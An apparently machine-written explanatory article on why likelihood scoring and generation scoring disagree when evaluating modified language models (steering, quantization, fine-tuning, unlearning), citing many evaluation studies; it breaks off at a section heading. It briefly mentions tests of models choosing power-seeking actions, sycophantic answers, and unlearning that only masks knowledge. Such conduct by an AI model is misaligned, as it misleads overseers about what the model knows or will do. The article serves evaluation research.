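# Likelihood scoring and generation scoring of modified language models: why they disagree and which one safety claims can rest on

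## The two ways of scoring a model, and the four kinds of modification

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and can score them in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator supplies the candidate answers and checks the probability the model assigns to each, without having the model write anything. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the evaluator grades it.

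The choice of scoring method matters most when someone has changed a model and wants to measure the effect. A company may compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware, or a safety team may try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Both then compare scores from before and after the change. The two methods often give different results for that comparison, so the conclusion that a model is still safe, or has become safe, can depend on which one the evaluator used.

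### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The set of all tokens is the model's vocabulary. At each position, the model outputs a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Evaluators mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable token.

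Software generates text by picking one token for the next position, appending it to the prompt and running the model again, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads them out. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) samples at temperature 1 and excludes no tokens, so it draws from the model's unaltered probabilities. Other evaluators exclude unlikely tokens first, so their scores depend on that setting as well as on the model.

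### Scores computed from probabilities

Every likelihood score rests on the log-probability of some text *y* after a prompt *x*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the computation as their widely used software, the LM Evaluation Harness, performs it. The evaluator joins prompt and answer, runs the model once over the whole, and looks up the log-probability of each answer token at its position. The sum is

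log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

Likelihood scoring needs only one run of the model, because the model outputs predictions for all positions at once. The model bases each prediction on the evaluator's earlier tokens, whether or not it would have written them itself.

Letter scoring applies this to the option letters of a multiple-choice question. The prompt lists the options, and the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D counts as the model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, also use a stricter variant, in which the correct letter must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Both variants assume that the model would give its answer letter at the position the evaluator checks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026)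 reports a case where this assumption fails. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, a model scored 75.8% under a conventional likelihood setup with five worked examples in the prompt. The same weights scored 21.1% on the same questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the evaluator wrapped the prompt in a chat template (the markup that separates the turns of a conversation) and looked for the letter at the first position.

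Full-answer scoring compares the complete answer texts. Every extra token lowers the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which favors short answers, so evaluators usually divide the sum by the number of tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists two other corrections. One divides by the number of characters. The other subtracts the log-probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:", so that the score measures only how much the question changes the answer's log-probability. Across the 15 models tested, dividing by characters always gave the best scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while the subtraction always gave the best scores on the science questions of OpenBookQA.

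Some studies use no answer options and measure only the margin between two fixed answers. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a contest entry on detecting false statements about images, computes log P(True) − log P(False), after pooling spellings such as "True", "true" and "TRUE" so that tokenization does not decide the result. The margin is continuous, so it can change while the likelier answer stays the same. If the probabilities of True and False go from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.30 and 0.25, the margin falls from 1.10 to 0.18, but True remains the likelier answer. An evaluator will record a large effect if they report the margin and no effect if they report only the answer.

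Perplexity is computed on a fixed text, without a question. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Biderman and colleagues note that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, but a modified model normally keeps the original's tokenizer, so this problem rarely arises in before-and-after comparisons.

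### Scores computed from generated text

Grading free text is harder because a correct answer can be written in many ways. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of the field. The common generation scores are different, imperfect workarounds for it.

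Exact match checks whether the generated answer is identical to the reference, usually ignoring case and punctuation, and gives no partial credit. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE count how many of the reference's words or word sequences appear in the generated text. They give credit to near misses, but also to "the core is not iron" when the reference is "iron". An entailment score uses a separate model to check whether the generated text implies the reference answer. A judge model is a language model that grades the text against a written rubric. It can assess properties that have no reference text, such as whether a reply helps with a crime. However, Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a practitioners' guide, warns that judge models have biases that are harder to spot than those of human graders.

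With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator must first extract the chosen option from the generated text, and this step alone can change the score substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports scores from 54.59% to 90.37% for the same set of generated answers under three extraction rules.

Probabilities are enough to determine whether greedy decoding would produce a target answer word for word. It would if each token of the answer is the most probable token at its position, which can be checked in a single run over the supplied text. The test covers only one exact string, so a model that fails it might still have given the same answer in other words.

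### One question scored three ways

Gu and colleagues illustrate the formats with a grade-school question: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz. The probabilities and generated reply below are invented to show the arithmetic.

For letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and all four options and ends in "Answer:". One run of the model gives the probabilities of the next token. Suppose they are 0.05 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.05 for D and 0.45 for the word "The", with the rest spread over other tokens. Letter scoring compares only the four letters and returns B, which is correct. Greedy decoding would instead begin with "The" and could go on to name any of the four materials. The model fails under the stricter variant of Feng and colleagues.

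In full-answer scoring, the prompt usually contains the question without the options, even when the question says "which of the following". The evaluator then scores each answer in turn as the text that follows "Answer:".

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron | 0.12 | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| basalt | 0.02, 0.90 | −4.02 | −2.01 |
| magma | 0.01, 0.70 | −4.96 | −2.48 |
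| quartz | 0.004, 0.80 | −5.74 | −2.87 |

The answer is iron if we use the sum but basalt if we use the average, because the second half of "basalt" is easy to predict from the first half, which raises the average. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) computes both versions on the same items for this reason.

For open generation, the evaluator asks what Earth's core is mostly made of and lets the model answer in its own words. Suppose it writes "Mostly iron, with some nickel." Exact match against "iron" gives a score of zero. Word overlap finds the one reference word among five generated words, for a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.33. A working entailment or judge model would accept the answer.

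### Question format and readout

The first and last of these computations differ in two ways that can vary independently. The last one uses a different question format, because the prompt no longer lists the options. It also uses a different readout, because the evaluator reads generated text instead of probabilities.

| Question format | Readout | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | Probabilities | The four letters (letter scoring) |
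| Options listed | Probabilities | The four answer texts (the "hybrid" form) |
| Options listed | Generated text | The option named in the text, against the key |
| Open-ended | Probabilities | The four answer texts (the "cloze" form) |
| Open-ended | Generated text | The free answer, against a reference or rubric |

Studies often change both dimensions of this table at once, the prompt format and the scored text. When Biderman and colleagues switched the ARC-Challenge science questions from the cloze form to letter scoring, Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4% and Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, but it is impossible to tell from these figures which change was responsible. On MMLU, they kept the options in the prompt and changed only the scored text, and Mistral-7B scored 48.3% on answer texts and 58.6% on letters. This comparison isolates the effect of the scored text, but both scores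 are likelihood scores. The two formulas of Feng and colleagues also differ in both format and scored text, because their letter scoring lists the options and their full-answer scoring leaves them out.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* comes closer to isolating the readout. It compares three existing implementations of MMLU, all with listed options and five worked examples. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% by letter probabilities, 63.7% by the letter it generated and 48.8% by the probability of the full answer. Falcon-40B scored lower than LLaMA-65B on the first two but higher on the third, at 52.7%. The prompts differed in small ways, such as a missing topic line, so some of the gap could come from format. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, avoided this problem by taking both the option probabilities and the written answer from the same prompt. Only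 a study that holds the format fixed can attribute a disagreement to the readout. For a modified model, the evaluator also needs both readouts of the same prompts from the original model.

### Why likelihood scoring became standard

Early large models were mainly text completers. Given a question, a model such as GPT-3 might continue with more questions or drift off the subject, and Wang and colleagues note that such completions often couldn't be interpreted as answers. Ranking supplied options avoided this problem. According to Gu and colleagues, the cloze form dates from the evaluation of GPT-3, whose developers got much better performance from it than from listed options. A poorly suited format can hide much of a model's ability. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model of that generation, scored 72.4% on the ARC-Easy questions with the cloze form and 26.5%, about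 chance, with letter scoring.

Likelihood scoring also takes less compute than generation scoring, because it runs the model once per supplied answer rather than once per token written. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, converted generation benchmarks to likelihood form and cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average.

The original reason for likelihood scoring has weakened, because models trained to follow instructions can answer questions directly. Open Evals reports that most evaluations are now generative. Many commercial services also withhold the probabilities that likelihood scoring needs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, had to leave GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its likelihood comparison for this reason. Likelihood scoring is still used for base models, which have had no instruction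 training, and Qian and colleagues still recommend the cloze form for small ones. It is also still used in research on modified models, where the researchers usually have the weights and can use either method.

### Steering, quantization, fine-tuning and unlearning

Steering changes a model's behavior while it runs by adding a vector to its activations, the intermediate values between input and output. The vector is a list of numbers meant to represent something like refusal or honesty. The stored weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

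Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and computation. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes a uniform scheme that divides the range of the numbers into equal steps and rounds each number to a step. Quantization isn't meant to change the model's behavior, so the evaluator has to find out whether it did.

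Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests, and others can use it to undo the refusals.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep. Feng and colleagues explain that, in the strictest sense, the result should be the same as a model that never trained on the forget set. In a looser sense, the model only has to refuse to produce the forget set's content, which it can do with the knowledge still in its weights.

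## What probability theory says about when the two scores must differ

Likelihood scoring and generation scoring start from the same next-token probabilities. When they disagree about a model, the cause is how the evaluator uses those probabilities: which ones to keep, whether to average them, and whether to reduce them to a single answer. We can derive most of these disagreements without running an experiment. Below, numbers without a named source are illustrations, and log-probabilities are in nats (natural logarithm units).

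### Probability outside the listed options

Letter scoring ranks the options against each other and ignores the probability of anything else the model might write. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) note in *Beyond Probabilities* that this guarantees an answer from the list.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a modification makes the model start most of its replies with something else, such as a refusal.

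| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| A's share of the two options | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Answer by letter scoring | A | A |
| How often sampling produces A | 60% | 1.2% |

Letter scoring gives the same answer before and after the modification, and even A's share falls only from 0.67 to 0.60, but the model now writes A one-fiftieth as often. If A is a dangerous answer, an evaluator who uses letter scoring will conclude that the modification did nothing, and one who samples the model's answers will conclude that it nearly solved the problem. Both scores are correct, but A's share measures how likely A is relative to B, while the sampling rate measures how often a user would see A.

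Letter scoring can also overstate a change. If the two options together hold only 2% of the probability before and after a modification, and the modification swaps their values of 0.012 and 0.008, letter scoring records a changed answer even though the other 98% of the model's replies may be exactly the same.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much information is lost when scoring is restricted to the listed options. To explain why multiple-choice accuracy is so hard to predict from training compute, they split its calculation into steps: take the log-probability of the correct answer, convert it to a probability, divide by the total probability of the listed options, and pick the highest. After each step they checked, question by question, how well the score correlated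 with training compute within a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions with the raw log-probability, but for only 40% after dividing by the options' total. Picking the highest option weakened it further. Their models were unmodified, but the same arithmetic applies to modified ones. Dividing by the options' total makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

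The total probability a model gives the answer options is a separate quantity from how it divides that probability among them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six models. Showing the models MMLU's answer options without the question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12. Across prompts with different numbers of worked examples, the rank correlation between the options' total probability and MMLU accuracy was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and −0.84 for the base model OPT 30B. A modification could therefore change either quantity without changing the other, and letter scoring measures only how the probability is divided.

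### One answer, many wordings

A model assigns probability to strings, but an evaluator usually cares about an answer, which many strings can express. The probability that the model gives a certain answer is a sum over all of its wordings:

P(answer | *x*) = P(wording 1 | *x*) + P(wording 2 | *x*) + …

Full-answer scoring measures one term of this sum. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the resulting problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, every synonym takes probability from the wording the evaluator listed. Their leading example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The listed answer is "whirlpool bath", but a model is far more likely to write "bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed. In another, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North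 America, but when the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", it gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Wording can change a score substantially. When asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. To check that wording was responsible, Holtzman and colleagues put each reason in the prompt and scored the same sentence, that the bar closed, after each one. The log-probability was about −12 with either reason.

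They also proposed a correction for how likely each wording is in general, much like the subtraction in the OLMES standard. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0% without any change to the model. Models of that generation answered without seeing the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models they tested, which did best with the options in the prompt.

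Modifying a model can change how it words an answer, and an evaluator can mistake this for a change in the answer itself. Suppose the original model answers the question about North America with "USA" with probability 0.50, other correct wordings with probability 0.30, and "Canada" with probability 0.10. After fine-tuning on fuller replies, "USA" falls to 0.05 and the other correct wordings rise to 0.75. The model still answers correctly 80% of the time, but its result on a comparison of "USA" with "Canada" changes from right to wrong. If an unlearning method had caused the same shift, the drop in "USA" would look like a 90% reduction in knowledge, although the model would reveal the fact as often as before.

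In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used three measures to estimate how often a model would give dangerous instructions. The probability of one fixed harmful sentence takes a single run of the model to compute, but it misses the same instructions with the words in another order. The probability of one informative keyword within that sentence also takes a single run and is usually higher, but it assumes the model has already been given the words before it. The share of sampled replies that contain the keyword comes closest to what they wanted to estimate, but it takes much more computation because the keyword can appear anywhere in a reply.

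### Supplied text and the model's own mistakes

When an evaluator scores a supplied answer, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. If the model would have chosen a wrong twentieth token, the score drops a little at that token, but the model still predicts the twenty-first from the correct text. When the model generates the answer itself, the wrong token stays, and the model predicts the later tokens from text that includes it.

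*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the simplest version of the argument. If there is a single correct response of *L* tokens, and the model has a chance ε of picking a wrong token at each position given that all earlier tokens were right, then the whole response is correct with probability (1 − ε)^*L*. With a 1% chance of error per token, this probability is about 13% for a 200-token response and 4.9% for a 300-token response.

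A score averaged per token may barely change when a model becomes much less likely to generate a flawless long answer. Suppose a modification lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.999 to 0.99. Perplexity on the correct text rises from 1.001 to 1.010, an increase of less than 1%, while the share of flawless 300-token answers falls from 74% to 4.9%. The summed log-probability of the whole answer drops from −0.3 to −3.0, which corresponds to those two percentages, but dividing by the length hides the change.

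Scores on correct text don't measure what happens after the model makes a mistake. It might recover, or one mistake might make the next more likely. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied a bound from imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. If the average error per step on correct text is ε, the total error over *T* generated steps lies between *T*ε, when mistakes don't affect later steps, and *T*²ε in the worst case. They measured the accumulated error in text from a small GPT-2 model, using a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for the true distribution, and found that it grew almost quadratically. The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on correct text, but at only 0.40 with the length-adjusted accumulated error in generated text. Under greedy decoding, the model kept repeating a sentence about a naval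 blockade, despite a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on that kind of text.

An earlier paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found a milder effect. It compared how well models continued real text and text they had generated themselves. Continuations of real text were better, but the difference was limited and didn't seem to grow as generation went on.

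A more recent experiment suggests that the answer depends on the kind of model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns, looking up one number at each turn. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, and got steadily worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment counts turns rather than tokens, but its error-free history corresponds to the evaluator's supplied text. For models that answer directly, a score on correct text can therefore overstate how well they do on their own, and reasoning seems to remove much of that risk.

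There are also good reasons not to take the 4.9% figure literally. It assumes a single correct response, but in free text a different word often isn't a mistake. It also assumes a constant slip rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a few key tokens carry most of the risk and that the error rate of the others tends to zero as the context builds up. With *k* key tokens among *n*, and error rates e_key for the key tokens and e_non for the rest, the chance of a correct text becomes (1 − e_key)^*k* · (1 − e_non)^(*n*−*k*). If only ten of the 300 tokens have a 1% chance of error and the rest have none, about 90% of answers are free of slips.

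Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another alternative for tasks such as arithmetic, where only one output is correct. They argue that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula predicts accuracy from task complexity, and it fitted Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on most of the tasks they tried. If they are right, a modification that adds a little internal noise could ruin long answers but leave short ones intact, and an evaluator who scores short supplied answers wouldn't notice the damage.

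### The threshold in greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a change in probability affects the output only if it changes which token is most probable. Suppose a target answer has a single rival, and a modification raises the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers the rival's from 0.90 to 0.60. The log-probability margin rises from −2.20 to −0.41, a gain of 1.79 nats. Sampling at temperature 1 now produces the target four times as often, but greedy decoding still produces the rival on every question with these probabilities.

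A much smaller change can have the opposite result. If the target's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the margin grows by only 0.08 nats, but every greedy answer switches. An evaluator who reports margins and one who reports greedy answers could rank these two modifications in opposite order.

Likelihood scoring can also apply this threshold, and whether it does determines which kind of generation the score estimates. An answer's average probability over many questions estimates how often the model gives that answer when sampling. The share of questions on which the answer is the more likely one estimates how often the model gives it under greedy decoding. If a sycophantic answer has a probability of 0.40 on every question, the average is 40% and the share is zero. If it has a probability of 1 on four questions in ten and zero on the rest, both are 40%. Two studies can therefore report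 different amounts of sycophancy in the same model and both be correct.

Changing the temperature moves the result between these two cases. At a temperature of 0.5, the target in the first example would go from 1.2% to 31% of samples, instead of from 10% to 40%. Jones and colleagues used both quantities when they tested whether instructions at the start of a conversation could lead a model to choose power-seeking actions. They forecast the probability of the power-seeking option and counted how often it passed 0.5, which means the model selects it when there are two options. They caution that answers to such multiple-choice questions might not reflect the model's behavior on open-ended prompts.

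With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. For example, a model might start its reply to the question about Earth's core with "It" at probability 0.60 or "Iron" at 0.40. "Iron" is a complete answer, while "It" leads to ten different sentences, each with a probability of 0.06. Full-answer scoring would rank "Iron" far above any of the ten, but greedy decoding would never produce it.

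### Averages and rare failures

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, present an extreme case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Their subject was models that generate images, but the argument holds for any probabilistic model. Let *p* be an excellent model and *q* one that produces noise. Build a third model that uses *p* 1% of the time and *q* otherwise. The log-likelihood it assigns to a real example *x* is

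log[0.01 *p*(*x*) + 0.99 *q*(*x*)] ≥ log *p*(*x*) − log 100.

The third model produces noise 99% of the time, yet its log-likelihood drops by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats per example. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can be thousands of nats apart even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, so nobody would notice such a small drop.

Suppose a modified language model answers any prompt as the original did 1% of the time and writes noise the rest of the time. The log-probability of a supplied 500-token answer falls by 4.61 nats, or 0.009 per token, which raises a perplexity of 20 to only 20.2. The ranking of supplied answers hardly changes, because the modification multiplies each of their original probabilities by the same 0.01. An evaluator would discover that the model is useless only by having it generate answers. On a five-token answer, however, the same 4.61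 nats would raise perplexity from 20 to about 50, which any evaluator would notice.

Theis and colleagues point out that neither good likelihoods nor good samples guarantee the other. A model that stores its training images and reproduces them will generate convincing pictures but assign very low likelihood to images it hasn't stored. Good generated text therefore doesn't prove that a model's likelihoods are good.

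The reverse mixture, which behaves normally in 99% of its replies and badly in 1%, is a more realistic danger, because no one would deploy a model that writes noise 99% of the time. By the same inequality, mixing in the bad behavior lowers the log-likelihood of an entire text by at most 0.01 nats, however long the text is, so a perplexity test has essentially no chance of detecting it.

Averages over questions also hide rare failures. If each of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, the average rate is 0.1%, but a user who asks them all has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single question is likely to draw a harmful reply. A model that will give harmful replies at the scale of a public service can give none in a test of a few hundred questions.

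Generation scoring has no natural advantage on this point. If the chance of a harmful reply is 0.1%, an evaluator who samples 100 replies will see none of them about 90% of the time. An evaluator who knows the wording to look for can compute that probability in one run of the model. Jones and colleagues computed such probabilities for specific harmful outputs on a small set of questions and extrapolated from the highest ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases.

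### Why modification may widen the gap

Everything so far also applies to unmodified models. If the two scores disagreed by the same amount before and after a modification, the disagreement would cancel out when comparing the modified model with the original, and would do little harm. The disagreement becomes a problem when the modification changes its size. There are two reasons to expect this to happen often, a prediction tested by the experiments on steered, quantized, fine-tuned and unlearned models.

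Researchers usually build or tune an intervention using one readout. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a steering vector and keeps the one with the best letter score, and that the versions' effects on the two readouts are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On the readout the team didn't use, the same version lies on average only 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, because the team unknowingly selected for some improvement that was specific to letter scoring.

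Training should have a stronger effect than selection, because it acts directly on one of the two scores. As Bachmann and Nagarajan explain, ordinary training raises the probability of each supplied token given the correct tokens before it, which is what a likelihood score on similar text measures. An unlearning method that lowers the probability of the reference answers in its forget set lowers that same quantity. The unlearning objective does not include other wordings of the same fact, or what the model writes once it has started a reply in its own way.

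The other reason is that many modifications are likely to move probability away from the listed options. Training a model to refuse makes the opening words of a refusal more likely and every option letter less likely. A strong steering vector, or heavy damage from compression, could push the model toward text that answers no question. In each case, the model could still rank the options in the same order while giving all of them very little probability, as in the example with A and B.

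Some modifications should bring the two scores closer together, such as fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer in the expected format. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that FLAN-T5 and another instruction-tuned model put most of their probability on the listed options even without a worked example, while base models needed at least one.

If these predictions are right, an intervention should look more effective on the readout its designers used than on the other, and the two readouts should disagree most where the options have lost the most probability. If instead the two readouts of a modified model differ no more than those of the original on the same prompts, modification does not add to the disagreement.

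### When the scores must agree

When the model samples its answers, the likelihood score equals the expected generation score by the definition of probability, provided that certain conditions hold. The evaluator must use the same prompt for both scores, add up the probabilities of all wordings of an answer, and not divide by the total of the listed options. The model must sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, and the grader must recognize the answer whenever it appears. The measured scores then differ only by chance. For an answer with a probability of 0.60, the generation score from 100 samples will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 60%. In practice, an evaluator can meet these conditions when the answer is a single token in a fixed format, but almost never when it is a free sentence.

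Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce an answer word for word if the complete answer, including the marker that ends it, has a probability above 0.5. The probability of the whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and no factor can be smaller than the product. Each token therefore has a probability above 0.5 at its position, which makes it the most probable token there. If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding produces it whenever it is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary, and the stricter letter scoring of Feng and colleagues checks this condition. The model must also stop there, or at least not go on to contradict itself.

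Wiegreffe and colleagues give a condition that an evaluator can check without knowing all the wordings. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, synonyms can't change the choice. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and strings outside the list share the remaining 0.10. Even if all those strings were synonyms of "puddle", they would raise its total to only 0.45. The condition also implies that the leading option is more probable than any string outside the list, so greedy decoding will produce that option if it is a single token. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have affected instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of the questions in each of three datasets.

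In a before-and-after comparison, both models have to meet the condition on the same question. In the example with A and B, only the original model does. Before the modification, the probability outside the options is 0.10 and the gap between them is 0.30, so letter scoring and greedy decoding must both return A. Afterwards, the probability outside is 0.98 and the gap is 0.004, so the letter score is no longer evidence of what the model will write. The evaluator can check the condition without another run, because the run that gives the probabilities of the options also gives the probability outside them.

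## Paired measurements on models nobody has modified further

To interpret a disagreement between a modified model's two readouts, an evaluator needs to know the share of questions on which the original model's readouts disagree. Published values for this baseline range from zero to nearly 80%. Some of that variation comes from the choice of model and likelihood score, but much of it seems to come from how the prompt ends and where in the reply the evaluator looks for the answer.

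### First-token probabilities and written answers

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, February 2024) gave multiple-choice questions to six instruction-tuned models. For each prompt, it compared letter scoring at the first position of the reply with the option the model chose in its greedy reply. The format stayed fixed, so only the readout differed. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, and each appeared ten times with its options in a different order. A classifier extracted the choices from the OpinionQA replies with 99% accuracy, so extraction errors explain very little of the OpinionQA result.

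On the opinion questions, letter scoring and written answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals were a major cause. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of these questions in writing, while letter scoring still produced an answer to each. A considerable part of the mismatch had other causes. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", letter scoring of Llama-2-70B-Chat returned C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

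On MMLU, generation scoring and likelihood scoring of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave different answers on 51.4% of questions, but accuracy differed by only 6.1 points (41.0% from the model's written answers and 34.9% from the likelihoods of the answer letters). Comparing only the accuracies misses most of this disagreement because gains on some questions offset losses on others, and a switch between two wrong answers doesn't change accuracy.

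In *Look at the Text*, the April 2024 follow-up, Wang and colleagues asked which readout is more stable when the options are reordered or typos are added. They measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. Reordering the options gave an entropy of 1.04 for Llama-2-7B-Chat's letter scores and 0.68 for its written answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose readouts disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, the entropy was 0.52 for both. The readouts disagreed most often for Gemma-7B-Instruct, on 56.8% of questions, and it scored 30.2% by letters and 50.8% by written answers.

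The follow-up also found a simple cause. Llama-2 models always started their replies with a space token, and Gemma usually started with "Answer:", so the first position was the wrong place to look for a letter. Reading the letter one or two tokens later made letter scoring slightly more stable, though still less so than the written answers. But a stable answer isn't necessarily a valid measurement. A model that refuses a question under every ordering counts as perfectly stable, which may explain part of the written answers' advantage on opinion questions.

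### Why Lyu et al. found better agreement in chat models

Lyu and colleagues compared ten base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on the reading test Belebele. Written answers and likelihood scoring agreed least in base models. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-1-7B's written answers matched full-answer scoring on only 21.2% of questions. LLaMA-2-7B's matched full-answer scoring on 24.7% and letter scoring on 26.4%, and its accuracy was 43.1% under letter scoring but 21.3% in its written answers. The chat version's written answers matched letter scoring on 82.9% of questions but full-answer scoring on only 26.4%. A baseline for one kind of likelihood score therefore can't be used as a baseline for another.

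Lyu and colleagues compared tuned models with base models and concluded that instruction tuning improves agreement. This seems to contradict the large mismatches in *My Answer is C*, but Wang and colleagues tested no base models, and agreement can improve with tuning and still be poor. That explains only part of the conflict, because the two studies also report different figures for the same chat models on MMLU. The table gives the share of questions on which letter scoring and the written answer agree.

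| Model | Lyu and colleagues | *My Answer is C* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 81.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 76.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.2% | 84.9% (v0.1), 89.8% (v0.2) |

The prompt is the most likely explanation for the difference in the Llama-2 rows, because both teams tested the same models and used nearly equivalent measures. Agreement is 100% minus the mismatch rate, although the teams may have counted refusals differently. Lyu and colleagues ended their letter-scoring prompt with "The correct answer is", after which a letter is a natural next token. Wang and colleagues asked for a single letter and read the first position of the reply, where Llama-2 writes a space. The difference disappears for the 70B model, which follows such instructions better.

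This explanation fails for Mistral, where the prompt with the extra words gave much lower agreement. Mistral is also an exception to the benefit of instruction tuning on MMLU, since the two readouts agreed on 43.5% of questions for its base version. Neither team tried both prompts on the same model, so the cause remains uncertain. Lyu and colleagues' design also isolates the readout less well. Some of the written replies they print begin with "The correct answer is", which suggests that only the likelihood prompts contained those words. If so, the format changed slightly along with the readout.

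### Misgendering: three datasets in parallel versions

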